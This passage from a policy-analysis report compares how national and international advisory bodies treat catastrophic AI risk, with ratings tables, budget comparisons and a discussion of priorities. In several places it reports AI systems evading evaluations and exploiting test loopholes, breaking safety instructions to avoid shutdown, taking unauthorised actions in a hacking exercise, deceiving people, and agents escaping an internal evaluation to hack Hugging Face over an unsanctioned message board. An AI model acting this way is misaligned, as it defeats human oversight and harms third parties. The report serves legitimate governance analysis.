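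The government nominees could give technical advice but could not veto a sentence, whereas governments approve the UN climate panel's summaries for policymakers line by line. The main weakness of the arrangement is Britain's role, because its government provides much of the secretariat and owns the copyright. However, the writers come from universities and research groups in several countries, and the senior advisers include both Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have warned that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and Arvind Narayanan, who is sceptical of such predictions.

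The 2026 edition lists nominees from 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. Every government in this comparison took part except that of the United States, which had supported the first edition but, Bengio confirmed, declined to back the second. American academics still served as writers and advisers, so the edition lost political support more than expertise. The loss of political support matters because the American government has the most influence over the leading developers. The text also carries a notice that it does not necessarily represent any government's views, so taking part does not imply endorsement.

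### What changed between the two editions

Bengio and colleagues restricted the 2026 International AI Safety Report to "emerging risks" from the most capable systems, partly to complement the new UN panel. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Of the eight risks that remain in the 2026 edition, three could plausibly lead to catastrophe: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control.

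The evidence on misuse had grown by the second edition. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The safeguards were a precaution and do not prove that a novice could succeed. According to the report, it is hard to tell how much practical obstacles still hold attackers back. The evidence is firmer on cyberattacks, which criminals and groups linked to governments already carry out with AI's help. In one competition an AI agent found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software. The report leaves open whether attackers or defenders will benefit more.

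Bengio and colleagues stated that current systems lacked the abilities to pose a risk of loss of control. But since the first edition, models had more often been able to tell tests from real use and had more often exploited loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss a dangerous ability before release. Bengio said that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

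The International AI Safety Report 2026 often explains why experts disagree. For example, it traces economists' differing forecasts about jobs largely to whether they assume AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people. A minister can then watch for evidence on that point. For the pace of AI progress, the report uses four OECD scenarios ranging from stagnation to acceleration. Loss of control is harder to treat this way because much of the evidence comes from laboratory studies, modelling and theory.

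Reporting a range of views makes it easier to keep catastrophic risk in the text, because a sceptic can accept that other experts fear an outcome without sharing that fear. But it also lets a government quote whichever view suits its policy. Even the two ministers who wrote forewords had different priorities. Britain's Kanishka Narayan wrote about trust, adoption and prosperity. India's Ashwini Vaishnaw supported thresholds for dangerous capabilities but tied safety to fair access to data and computing power.

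The team argued that AI was advancing too fast for an annual report to keep up, and it published two updates after the first edition, in October and November 2025. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), the November update, focused on technical safeguards and risk management. The 2026 edition covers only evidence published before December 2025 and appears not to have been updated since. Its reassurance about current systems therefore predates Mythos and the agents that broke out of OpenAI's tests.

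The International AI Safety Report is rated "studied" for both misuse and loss of control. It has a section on each relevant risk but makes no policy recommendations.

### The United Nations panel

The UN began with a temporary group, the High-level Advisory Body on AI, which Secretary-General António Guterres set up in 2023. Its 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, presented the UN as the leading forum for cross-border risks of this scale. Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, says the present scientific panel is a direct result of the group's recommendation. The advisory body has no rating here, because proposing a panel does not show how it treated either risk.

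The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The following February, it appointed the panel's 40 members to three-year terms by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). Russia and China voted in favour. Despite the American vote, the panel has two members from the United States, as many as from China. Balaraman Ravindran, who led the drafting of India's guidelines, is also a member. The co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

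Members serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government. The secretariat is a UN office, and the panel's donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private funder. The panel controls the content of its reports and must be relevant to policy without prescribing it.

Governments did, however, limit the panel to the "non-military domain" in the Assembly's resolution, so its first report did not cover autonomous weapons or other military uses of AI. A catastrophe that began with a military AI system would also fall outside the mandate of the panel, which is the UN's only standing scientific body on AI. The panel can study how terrorists, but not armies, might use a model to make a pathogen. The limit is especially hard to apply to cyberattacks, because criminals and armed forces can use the same tools.

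The panel met for the first time in March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July. A comprehensive report will follow in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). The preliminary report came out a few weeks before the first news that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) is blunter about control than the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also worked on. The panel finds that reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will not violate their instructions. In laboratory tests, some systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

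The panel also treats the use of AI to build AI as a threat to human control. Developers reportedly use AI to generate 75 per cent of their new code, and some forecasters expect the resulting feedback loop to speed up progress. In one set of AI research engineering tasks the panel cites, agents outperformed human researchers on work of up to two hours but succeeded less often on eight-hour tasks. The panel warns that newer models will have improved on those results.

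Its evidence on hacking is stronger. A frontier model found a flaw that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. On a test of 1,507 tasks in which agents try to reproduce known vulnerabilities, the best score rose from about 23 per cent to 83 per cent in a year. On biological weapons, the panel concludes that AI is lowering the expertise an attacker needs, but that scientists still poorly understand how large the risk is and what would have to happen for it to lead to a deliberate pandemic.

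### A wider agenda

The UN panel covers far more topics than the International AI Safety Report. Its eight main findings include the concentration of AI development in a few companies, the neglect of most of the world's languages, unequal access, and effects on human rights. Only the finding on AI agents deals mainly with losing control. The panel cites a UN count of 118 countries, most of them in the global South, that take no part in major discussions on governing AI. For many of these countries, mistranslated medical instructions are a more immediate problem than models that resist shutdown.

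The UN's text clearly includes catastrophic risk, but as one of many subjects. The panel warns of "catastrophic outcomes", but its examples of malicious use range from biotechnology to fraud and financial manipulation. Its plans for shorter briefs mention the environment, child safety and financial markets, but not weapons or loss of control, though it may add other subjects.

The two reports agree on the main dangers, but they are not independent. Bengio helps lead both. Two other UN panel members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, are senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report, which the UN panel also cites several times. Both reports describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments must act before the evidence is clear or risk acting too late. A minister should treat their agreement as one well-reviewed assessment, not two separate confirmations.

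The UN panel narrowly earns a rating of "urged" for both misuse and loss of control, despite its mandate not to prescribe policy. It calls AI agents "a step change that demands action". It asks for measurable human oversight and better preparation with operators of critical infrastructure, so that society does not deploy systems that could cause catastrophic harm. It also says it is important to close the gap in safeguards between open and closed models as open models become capable of threatening national infrastructure.

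Guterres was more direct at the launch, telling governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). His words do not count towards the panel's rating because he is not a member. The panel's work then informed a meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, which Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes as the first international AI forum to include all 193 UN member states.

### The network and its new name

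The safety institutes formed their own network in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. The largest countries differ most in their participation in the three international projects.

| | International AI Safety Report, 2026 | UN panel | Network of institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No nominee | Government voted against; two American members | Member |
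| China | Nominee | Government voted in favour; two Chinese members | Not a member |
| India | Nominee | One Indian member | Not a member |
| Britain | Nominee and part of the secretariat | One British member | Member and coordinator |

None of the three has the support of both the American and the Chinese governments, which makes the two countries' direct talks more important.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. DSIT's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Adam Beaumont, then interim director of the British institute, said it would support partners in developing "rigorous, practical ways of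 testing advanced AI".

Shared testing methods matter because small differences in a test can produce very different results. Suppose an AI agent has a 20 per cent chance of breaking into a practice network on each attempt. An institute that allows one attempt will report a success rate of 20 per cent. An institute that allows ten independent attempts, and counts the test as passed if any of them succeeds, will report about 89 per cent. Both results are correct, but a minister who compared them could easily conclude that the second institute had tested a much more dangerous model.

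The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little digital training material than in English. Joint tests, such as the multilingual exercises that Singapore and Britain led, let the institutes find such differences. Network members have also tested AI agents together, including for cyber threats.

### Retreat or narrowing?

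Some observers saw the new name as part of a wider retreat from safety. *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) placed it in a series of similar changes. The British and American institutes had both dropped "safety" from their names earlier that year. The British announcement partly supports this interpretation, since it presents trust in AI as vital to adoption and growth and does not mention weapons or loss of control.

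The other interpretation is that the members settled on work they could all share. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes a long-term emphasis on rigorous and comparable ways to evaluate capabilities and risks. The members had been exchanging knowledge about evaluation from the start. An American centre that opposes burdensome regulation and a European office that enforces regulation can both use better tests. As with the Singapore Consensus, members can agree on research without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is.

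The network's work fits the narrowing explanation better. Its members later met in Seoul to continue setting out best practice in evaluation, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. The United States was still a member when the new name was announced, although its government later withheld support from the International AI Safety Report and voted against the UN panel. A retreat may still explain why "safety" disappeared, because a shared name has to suit the most reluctant member. But a name is weak evidence of what an institute does, since Britain's institute warned the prime minister about loss of control after it was itself renamed.

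Narrowing also limits what the network can do. Ten governments can use a shared method to determine which of two models is better at hacking, but not to decide how much hacking ability is too much. The method also doesn't give anyone access to a model. Britain was involved in the dispute over access in September 2026 even though it was the coordinator. Better methods could still help Britain with the standards it plans to publish as part of Burnham's G20 proposal.

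The network is rated at least "named only" for misuse because its joint tests covered cyber threats. Published results on weapons or on attacks against essential services would raise the rating to "studied". The network has no rating for loss of control. Its stated focus on measurement could include tests of whether models evade their operators, but this does not show that members have run any together.

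## Why some bodies take up catastrophic risk and others leave it out

The table compares the bodies on the features most likely to explain their differences. A dash means the answer is unclear or does not apply, and "named" is short for "named only".

| Body | Kind | Appointed by or answers to | Money and staff | Unreleased models | Control over publication | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
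| UK: Government Office for Science | Chief scientist's office | Prime minister and Cabinet Secretary | – | No (2023) | Office; private advice stays private | Studied | Studied |
| UK: Alan Turing Institute | Outside research institute | Independent charity | – | – | Institute | Urged | Urged |
| UK: AI Security Institute | Safety institute | Ministry | £66m a year; about 100 staff (May 2026) | Yes, voluntary | Institute, inside a ministry | Studied | Urged |
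| US: testing centre (CAISSI) | Safety institute | Commerce Department | About $15m; 30 staff at most (2026) | Yes, voluntary | Officials; White House reportedly intervened | Studied | Named |
| US: National Security Commission on AI | Council, 2018–2021 | Congress | 15 members | – | Commission | Urged | Named |
| US: National AI Advisory Committee | Council | Commerce Secretary | About 24 members | – | Committee | No rating | At least named |
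| US: AI Safety and Security Board | Council, 2024–2025 | Homeland Security | 22 members | – | Department | Studied | At most named |
| US: PCAST under Biden | Council | President | – | – | Council, in open meetings | At most named | At most named |
| US: PCAST under Trump | Council | President | 13 first members (March 2026) | – | Council, under openness rules | Pending | Pending |
| US: Super Intelligence Force | Task force of officials | President | No budget (October 2026) | No power to demand them | Force; may keep findings secret | Studied | Named |
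| EU: AI Office | Regulator | European Commission | – | Can demand information | Commission | Studied | Studied |
| EU: scientific panel | Council | European Commission | 60 members (June 2026) | Through the AI Office | – | Studied | Studied |
| EU: Chief Scientific Advisors | Chief scientists | European Commission | – | – | – | At most named | Urged |
| France: AI commission | Council, 2023–2024 | Prime minister | – | – | – | At most named | At most named |
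| France: INESIA | Safety institute | Security secretariat and economy ministry | Four member bodies | – | – | At least named | No rating |
| China: national expert committee | Council | Science ministry | – | – | – | No rating | Named |
| China: TC260 | Standards committee | Internet regulator | – | – | Regulator guides the texts | Studied | Studied |
| China: safety association | Network of institutions | Unnamed government backer | No separate budget or staff evident (mid-2025) | – | – | Urged | Urged |
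| China: state-linked laboratories | Testing laboratories | State bodies | – | – | – | Studied | At least named |
| Japan: institute | Safety institute | Council of ministries | ¥8.8bn (2025); about 30 staff (March 2026) | Seeking access (July 2026) | – | Named | At most named |
| Japan: AI law working group | Government working group | Cabinet Office | – | – | Cabinet Office | Urged | No rating |
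| South Korea: institute | Safety institute | Science ministry, through ETRI | 18.8bn won; 21 staff (April 2025) | None known | – | No rating | No rating |
| Singapore: institute | Safety institute | Two public funders | S$50m for the host centre (from 2022) | None known | – | At least named | Studied |
| Canada: institute | Safety institute | Innovation ministry | C$50m over five years (from 2024) | None known | – | Named | Studied |
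| Australia: Chief Scientist's 2023 report | Commissioned report | Science minister | – | – | Government released it | At most named | At most named |
| Australia: institute | Safety institute | Industry department | About A$7m a year (2026) | – | – | At least named | Studied |
| India: scientific adviser and guidelines committee | Chief scientist and council | Government | – | – | Government | Named | Named |
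| India: institute | Safety institute | IndiaAI Mission | – | None known | – | At most named | At most named |
| International AI Safety Report | Expert report | Britain, with nominees from governments | Over 30 writers (2026) | – | Writers | Studied | Studied |
| UN scientific panel | Council | General Assembly | 40 members (February 2026) | – | Panel | Urged | Urged |
| Network of institutes | International network | Ten members | – | – | Members | At least named | No rating |

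### Why the budget figures conflict

Reports differ on how much more money the British institute has than the American centre, mainly because of a loan. In July 2026, Transformer put the British funding at almost six times the American. Mint compared about £66 million a year with $10 million, which implies a ratio of nearly nine. Transformer counted half of a two-year, $10 million loan to the American centre, and Mint left the loan out.

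At the exchange rate in The Indian Express' reprint of a New York Times article, £66 million is about $88 million, which is 5.9 times $15 million and 8.8 times $10 million. The lower ratio is the better comparison of what the two bodies could spend in 2026. The higher one counts only the money the American centre can rely on after the loan ends. The £360 million mentioned in the same article is the British institute's total backing, not a yearly budget. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) lists another £120 million for the institute in the October Budget, presumably part of the £500 million that Downing Street later announced for AI testing and cyber defence.

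Staff numbers are less reliable. ZDNet Korea's *英 정부, AI 보안연구소에 '1천200억원' 쏟았다* gives the British institute 130 staff at the end of 2024, including 60 researchers, but this doesn't match the New York Times' later count or the one from Japan's Cabinet Office. ZDNet Korea's figure of 18.8 billion won (about £10 million) for the South Korean institute also needs care, because more than half of it pays for a research programme rather than running the institute.

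### The wording of the commission

Australia provides the best evidence that advisers answer the question they are given. Its 2023 report was commissioned on applications of generative AI and covered only those applications, while its 2026 review of a break-in by an AI agent discussed misaligned behaviour.

Remits explain the choices of standing bodies less well. Loss of control has been part of the British institute's remit since 2023, so the remit cannot explain why its directors waited until November 2026 to warn the prime minister about it. In India, the government asked for rules suited to the country, but the drafters still listed loss of control as a risk.

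The wording of a request also partly reflects what ministers already believe. Ministers who ask whether people could lose control of AI, for example, already think it possible. The wording therefore helps to explain what a one-off report covers, but it is a much weaker guide to how strongly a permanent body will press the issue.

### Members' backgrounds

The French commission included the head of an AI developer and Meta's chief AI scientist, and gave catastrophic risk little weight. The UN panel, which Yoshua Bengio co-chairs, asked for action. This contrast does not by itself show that people from industry play the danger down and that academics play it up.

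Two cases count against that simple version. Eric Schmidt, Google's former executive chairman, led an American commission full of technology executives that urged the government to act on misuse. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a report for China's World Internet Conference, lists contributors from Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, yet warns that people have no rigorous guarantee of controlling a superintelligence. It asks developers to be cautious with research that could lead to one until they can show that it is safe. However, its writing group came mostly from institutions where Zeng Yi works, and Zeng has warned of human extinction for years. The people who write a report may therefore influence its treatment of catastrophic risk more than those who comment on the draft.

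The same few people also appear in several cases, so some of the agreement between these bodies is agreement among colleagues. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel, sits on the EU's panel and holds a Canadian research grant. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who chairs the EU's panel, led the World Internet Conference report with Zeng.

A change of members within one country would be a better test. This happened in the United States when Trump replaced the scientists on Biden's council with executives and investors, but the new council has not yet reported on model control.

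### Access to unreleased models

Access let the British institute collect evidence that nobody outside the companies could have collected without it. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) states that agents took 19 unauthorised actions in ten of the 122 runs of its July hacking exercise, and that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In some runs a faulty prompt had led the agent to think it could not succeed within the rules, but agents also took unauthorised actions when they had proper instructions.

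The institute could not tell when the agents knew they were dealing with real people. It still concluded that harm could now come from capable agents used in internal research, as well as from deliberate misuse. It could hardly have reached that judgement by studying published models alone.

Yet access to unreleased models does not predict the ratings well. Five bodies in the table have urged action on loss of control, but only one of them, the British institute, tests unreleased models. None of the five bodies that have urged action on misuse tests them. The American centre has access similar to the British institute's but a lower rating on loss of control.

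Britain's experience also suggests that a body can take catastrophic risk seriously without access to the newest models, though access improves the evidence. Its institute lacked access to some of them in September 2026 and issued its gravest warning two months later, relying partly on AI companies' figures.

### Control over publication

The two international panels control their own texts, and both kept catastrophic risk as a subject even though many governments would have preferred others. In the United States, officials reportedly told the testing centre in June 2026 to stop publishing assessments, so the public would probably not know if the centre has since found anything alarming about American models.

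But the centre's published assessments had never tested for loss of control, so the order does not explain the omission. Guidance that does concern control appeared after the White House had tightened its supervision. Eurasia Review's opinion article *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes this voluntary guidance, issued on 16 October by the standards agency NIST and two security agencies. The guidance defines a "control incident" as a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaches limits on its task or on human oversight, and that neither its operator nor an attacker directed.

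MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports plans for a working group on agents' capabilities, monitoring and containment. If the group examined how agents evade their operators, the American centre's rating on loss of control would rise to "studied".

China's standards committee also covers loss of control, and it works under a regulator's guidance. So a body whose publications are under political control can still write frankly about such risks when the leadership wants it to. Political control most clearly affects what outsiders can observe, so it may cause errors in the ratings as well as the differences between bodies.

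### Hosting frontier developers

Governments that host leading developers can easily talk to them and recruit their staff, and have more reason to worry about what happens in AI laboratories. The high scores of British and Chinese bodies are consistent with this. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites earlier work that found that leaders in both China and the United States were concerned about losing control of AI, and that the Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk tests increasingly resemble British and American ones. But Chinese laboratories had not yet systematically adopted the dangerous-capability tests that Western developers write into their safety policies.

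Hosting frontier developers also gives a government an industry to protect. The United States has the strongest developers, but its testing centre and the Super Intelligence Force have done no more than name loss of control as a risk. The French commission wanted a stronger national industry. Singapore and Australia, which have no frontier developer, have institutes or expert programmes that study loss of control.

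Changes over time are the strongest evidence against this explanation. The United States still had its leading developers when the government dropped "safety" from its centre's name in 2025, and Australia did not gain a developer between its two reviews. Wealth may also explain part of the difference, because high-income countries were better prepared overall in the World Internet Conference's comparison of 24 countries.

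### Events: the Hugging Face incident

*AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from the chair of the House of Commons science committee, says that the OpenAI agents that escaped an internal evaluation in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face had communicated through an unsanctioned message board.

OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, Anthropic reported separate incidents on 30 July, and the British institute reported its own on 4 August. Mondaq's *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures* warns against treating the three as one failure. OpenAI's agents broke out, Anthropic had misconfigured its tests, and the British institute had deliberately connected its agents to the internet.

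| Body or country | Before the July incident | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Institute already researching loss of control | 12 October: ministers announce measures on loss-of-control incidents. 29 November: institute warns the prime minister |
| United States | 14 May: workshop on AI incidents | 4 October: Trump announces the Force. 16 October: guidance on control incidents |
| European Union | Code of practice covers loss of control | 9 October: special panel meeting. 16 November: chief advisers call for stronger safeguards |
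| Australia | Institute studying alignment and agents | 10 November: ministers promise binding rules, after the Medicare breach |
| Japan | Government reacting to Mythos | 18 November: working group proposes duties, mainly against misuse |
| International AI Safety Report | February edition finds current systems lack the abilities for loss of control | No update known |
| UN panel | 1 July: report warns about control of agents | Next full report due in 2027 |

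No comparable change is known at the Canadian, Indian, Singaporean or South Korean institutes. This is only weak evidence that they ignored the incident, because an institute can redirect staff without announcing it.

British ministers changed how they spoke about superintelligence. In January the government called it "the subject of ongoing debate", according to Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). By October, AI minister Kanishka Narayan spoke of "the age of superintelligence" in a speech covered by LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*. He had also been promoted to attend Cabinet between the two statements, so the incident was not the only change in that period.

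Some of the work credited to July began earlier. In March, Narayan told Parliament that many experts took loss of control seriously and that the institute was researching it. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that the American workshop that led to the incident-response plans took place in May. That month, cyber agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand listed misaligned behaviour among the dangers of AI agents, according to TechTarget's *News brief*.

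Britain's change in November had at least two plausible triggers besides Hugging Face, both of them later. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that organisations around the world took websites offline on 22 October after AI models found critical flaws in the programming language PHP. Attackers also struck the Department for Work and Pensions before the British letter came out, and Burnham said the speed of the attack suggested that they had used AI.

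Events best explain when governments acted, but they explain little of what governments did. In response to the same incident, the EU's panel discussed whether people can still monitor the newest models, while the Super Intelligence Force focused on reporting and responsibility. Each government seems to have used the body and the priorities it already had.

### What should come first?

Some critics think advisers should not give catastrophic risk priority. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that governments should first deal with the demonstrable harms of job losses, bias and concentrated computing power, because nobody has observed recursive self-improvement or strategic misalignment in 60 years of research.

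That article appeared in December 2025, and its point about misalignment is weaker now because the British institute recorded agents deceiving real people without being told to, though the agents were pursuing an assigned task. The critics have a better case on self-improvement. Hyperdimensional, a newsletter by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, distinguishes AI that helps people build better AI from AI that plans and builds its successor alone. It cites a METR study, which found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, as strong evidence of the first, and finds almost no evidence of the second.

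#### Does the agenda serve the companies?

Critics also complain that talk of future catastrophe suits AI companies because it draws attention away from what their products do today. Iyer (2024) notes in *From Safety to Innovation* that the institutes' need for the companies' goodwill adds to this suspicion.

British examples from 2026 give that suspicion some support. Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, said Matt Clifford's plan to remain chair of ARIA, a public research funder, while taking a senior role at Anthropic was a clear conflict of interest. The new National AI Biosecurity Initiative will receive £165 million of public money and up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to techUK. Scientists who depend on donated models may find it harder to criticise the donors.

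Neither example shows that a company changed official advice. Fear of catastrophe can also lead to rules that companies dislike. The OpenAI employee who writes Hyperdimensional worries that alarm about AI self-improvement will lead to bans on useful research, although he supports mandatory audits and placing outside evaluators in the largest companies. If the catastrophe agenda simply served industry, the industry's allies would have little reason to resist parts of it.

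#### Why governments might put catastrophe first

Rishi Sunak, who created the British institute, told the New York Times that "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework." This argument is strongest for weapons, because only governments can check a model's answers against classified knowledge and negotiate with one another about a danger that crosses borders. People harmed by a biased lending system can complain, sue or switch banks afterwards, but those remedies can't undo an engineered epidemic.

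This is a reason for governments to take on the task, but not to give it most of their attention. Victims of biased software need public regulators too, and many never learn that software affected their case. The World Internet Conference report sensibly suggests responding quickly to fast-spreading harms such as fraud, monitoring slow changes in employment over the long term, and testing before release for urgent dangers that are hard to reverse. An adviser can divide the work this way without deciding which kind of harm matters most.

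*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) rejects a sharp boundary between catastrophic and other harms when it defines the field. That definition suits research on making systems follow instructions, which helps with both kinds of harm, but a team still has to choose between testing whether a model can help someone make nerve agents and testing whether it is biased in hiring.

#### Does one agenda displace the other?

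The most direct experiments suggest that attention to existential risk does not distract from AI's present harms, at least in public opinion. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, surveyed 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some read headlines about existential risk, others read headlines about present harms or benefits, and a control group read none. The existential risk headlines raised concern about catastrophe but did not consistently lower concern about present harms, which remained higher than concern about catastrophe.

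One of the three experiments hinted at displacement. Participants who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the result fell just short of significance after correction and did not recur in the larger study that followed. The participants were also reading headlines, not dividing a budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the experiments as evidence about individuals, which does not explain how funding, expertise and regulators' attention are allocated.

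Evidence about policy is more limited. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) points out that while existential risk was prominent, California passed laws on deepfakes and Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud and job losses. Trump later revoked Biden's AI directives, and the testing centre dropped "safety" from its name. In that case, hostility to regulation hurt both the catastrophic-risk agenda and the agenda on harms such as bias and fraud.

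The British institute comes closest to a trade-off between present harms and catastrophic risk, because in 2025 it dropped bias from its work and kept loss of control. But when ministers made that choice, they also added fraud and child abuse, which are present harms, so the change was more a move towards security than towards catastrophic risk.

The October 2026 Budget increased funding for both subjects, but very unequally. techUK counts at least £415 million for AI security and £23 million for an AI Economics Institute. Much of the security money will protect people from ordinary cybercrime, so the gap overstates the priority given to catastrophic risk. Transformer's *Britain's new AI minister actually 'gets' AI* reports that Narayan said, before these events, that he preferred to treat the two as "yes, and" instead of "either or". A government with hundreds of millions of pounds can do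 that more easily than an institute of 20 or 30 people, where there is a serious possibility that one subject will displace the other.

None of these studies tracked an advisory body's agenda, staff time and contacts with companies over several years. Doing so would be the best way to settle the dispute about industry influence.

### Limits of the method

Thirty-one bodies are too few to separate six explanations when the factors behind them tend to occur together. Countries with frontier developers also have better access, more experts from industry and more money. Comparing bodies within a country removes some of these differences, but only Australia has two reviews by one government with clearly different questions, and AI progressed for three years between them.

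Some ratings could prove wrong if secret advice were known. The American centre still tests models that it does not write about, Chinese academics brief leaders in private, and a chief scientist may give their strongest warning in conversation. A body that publishes a lot will tend to score higher than one that speaks only to ministers, even if the second is more worried and more influential.

The World Internet Conference's comparison of 24 countries has the same weakness, since it also relies on public information, and it warns against treating its results as a ranking. It found reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses in only six countries. Elsewhere, an adviser may have said nothing about escaped agents only because nobody had to report them to the government.
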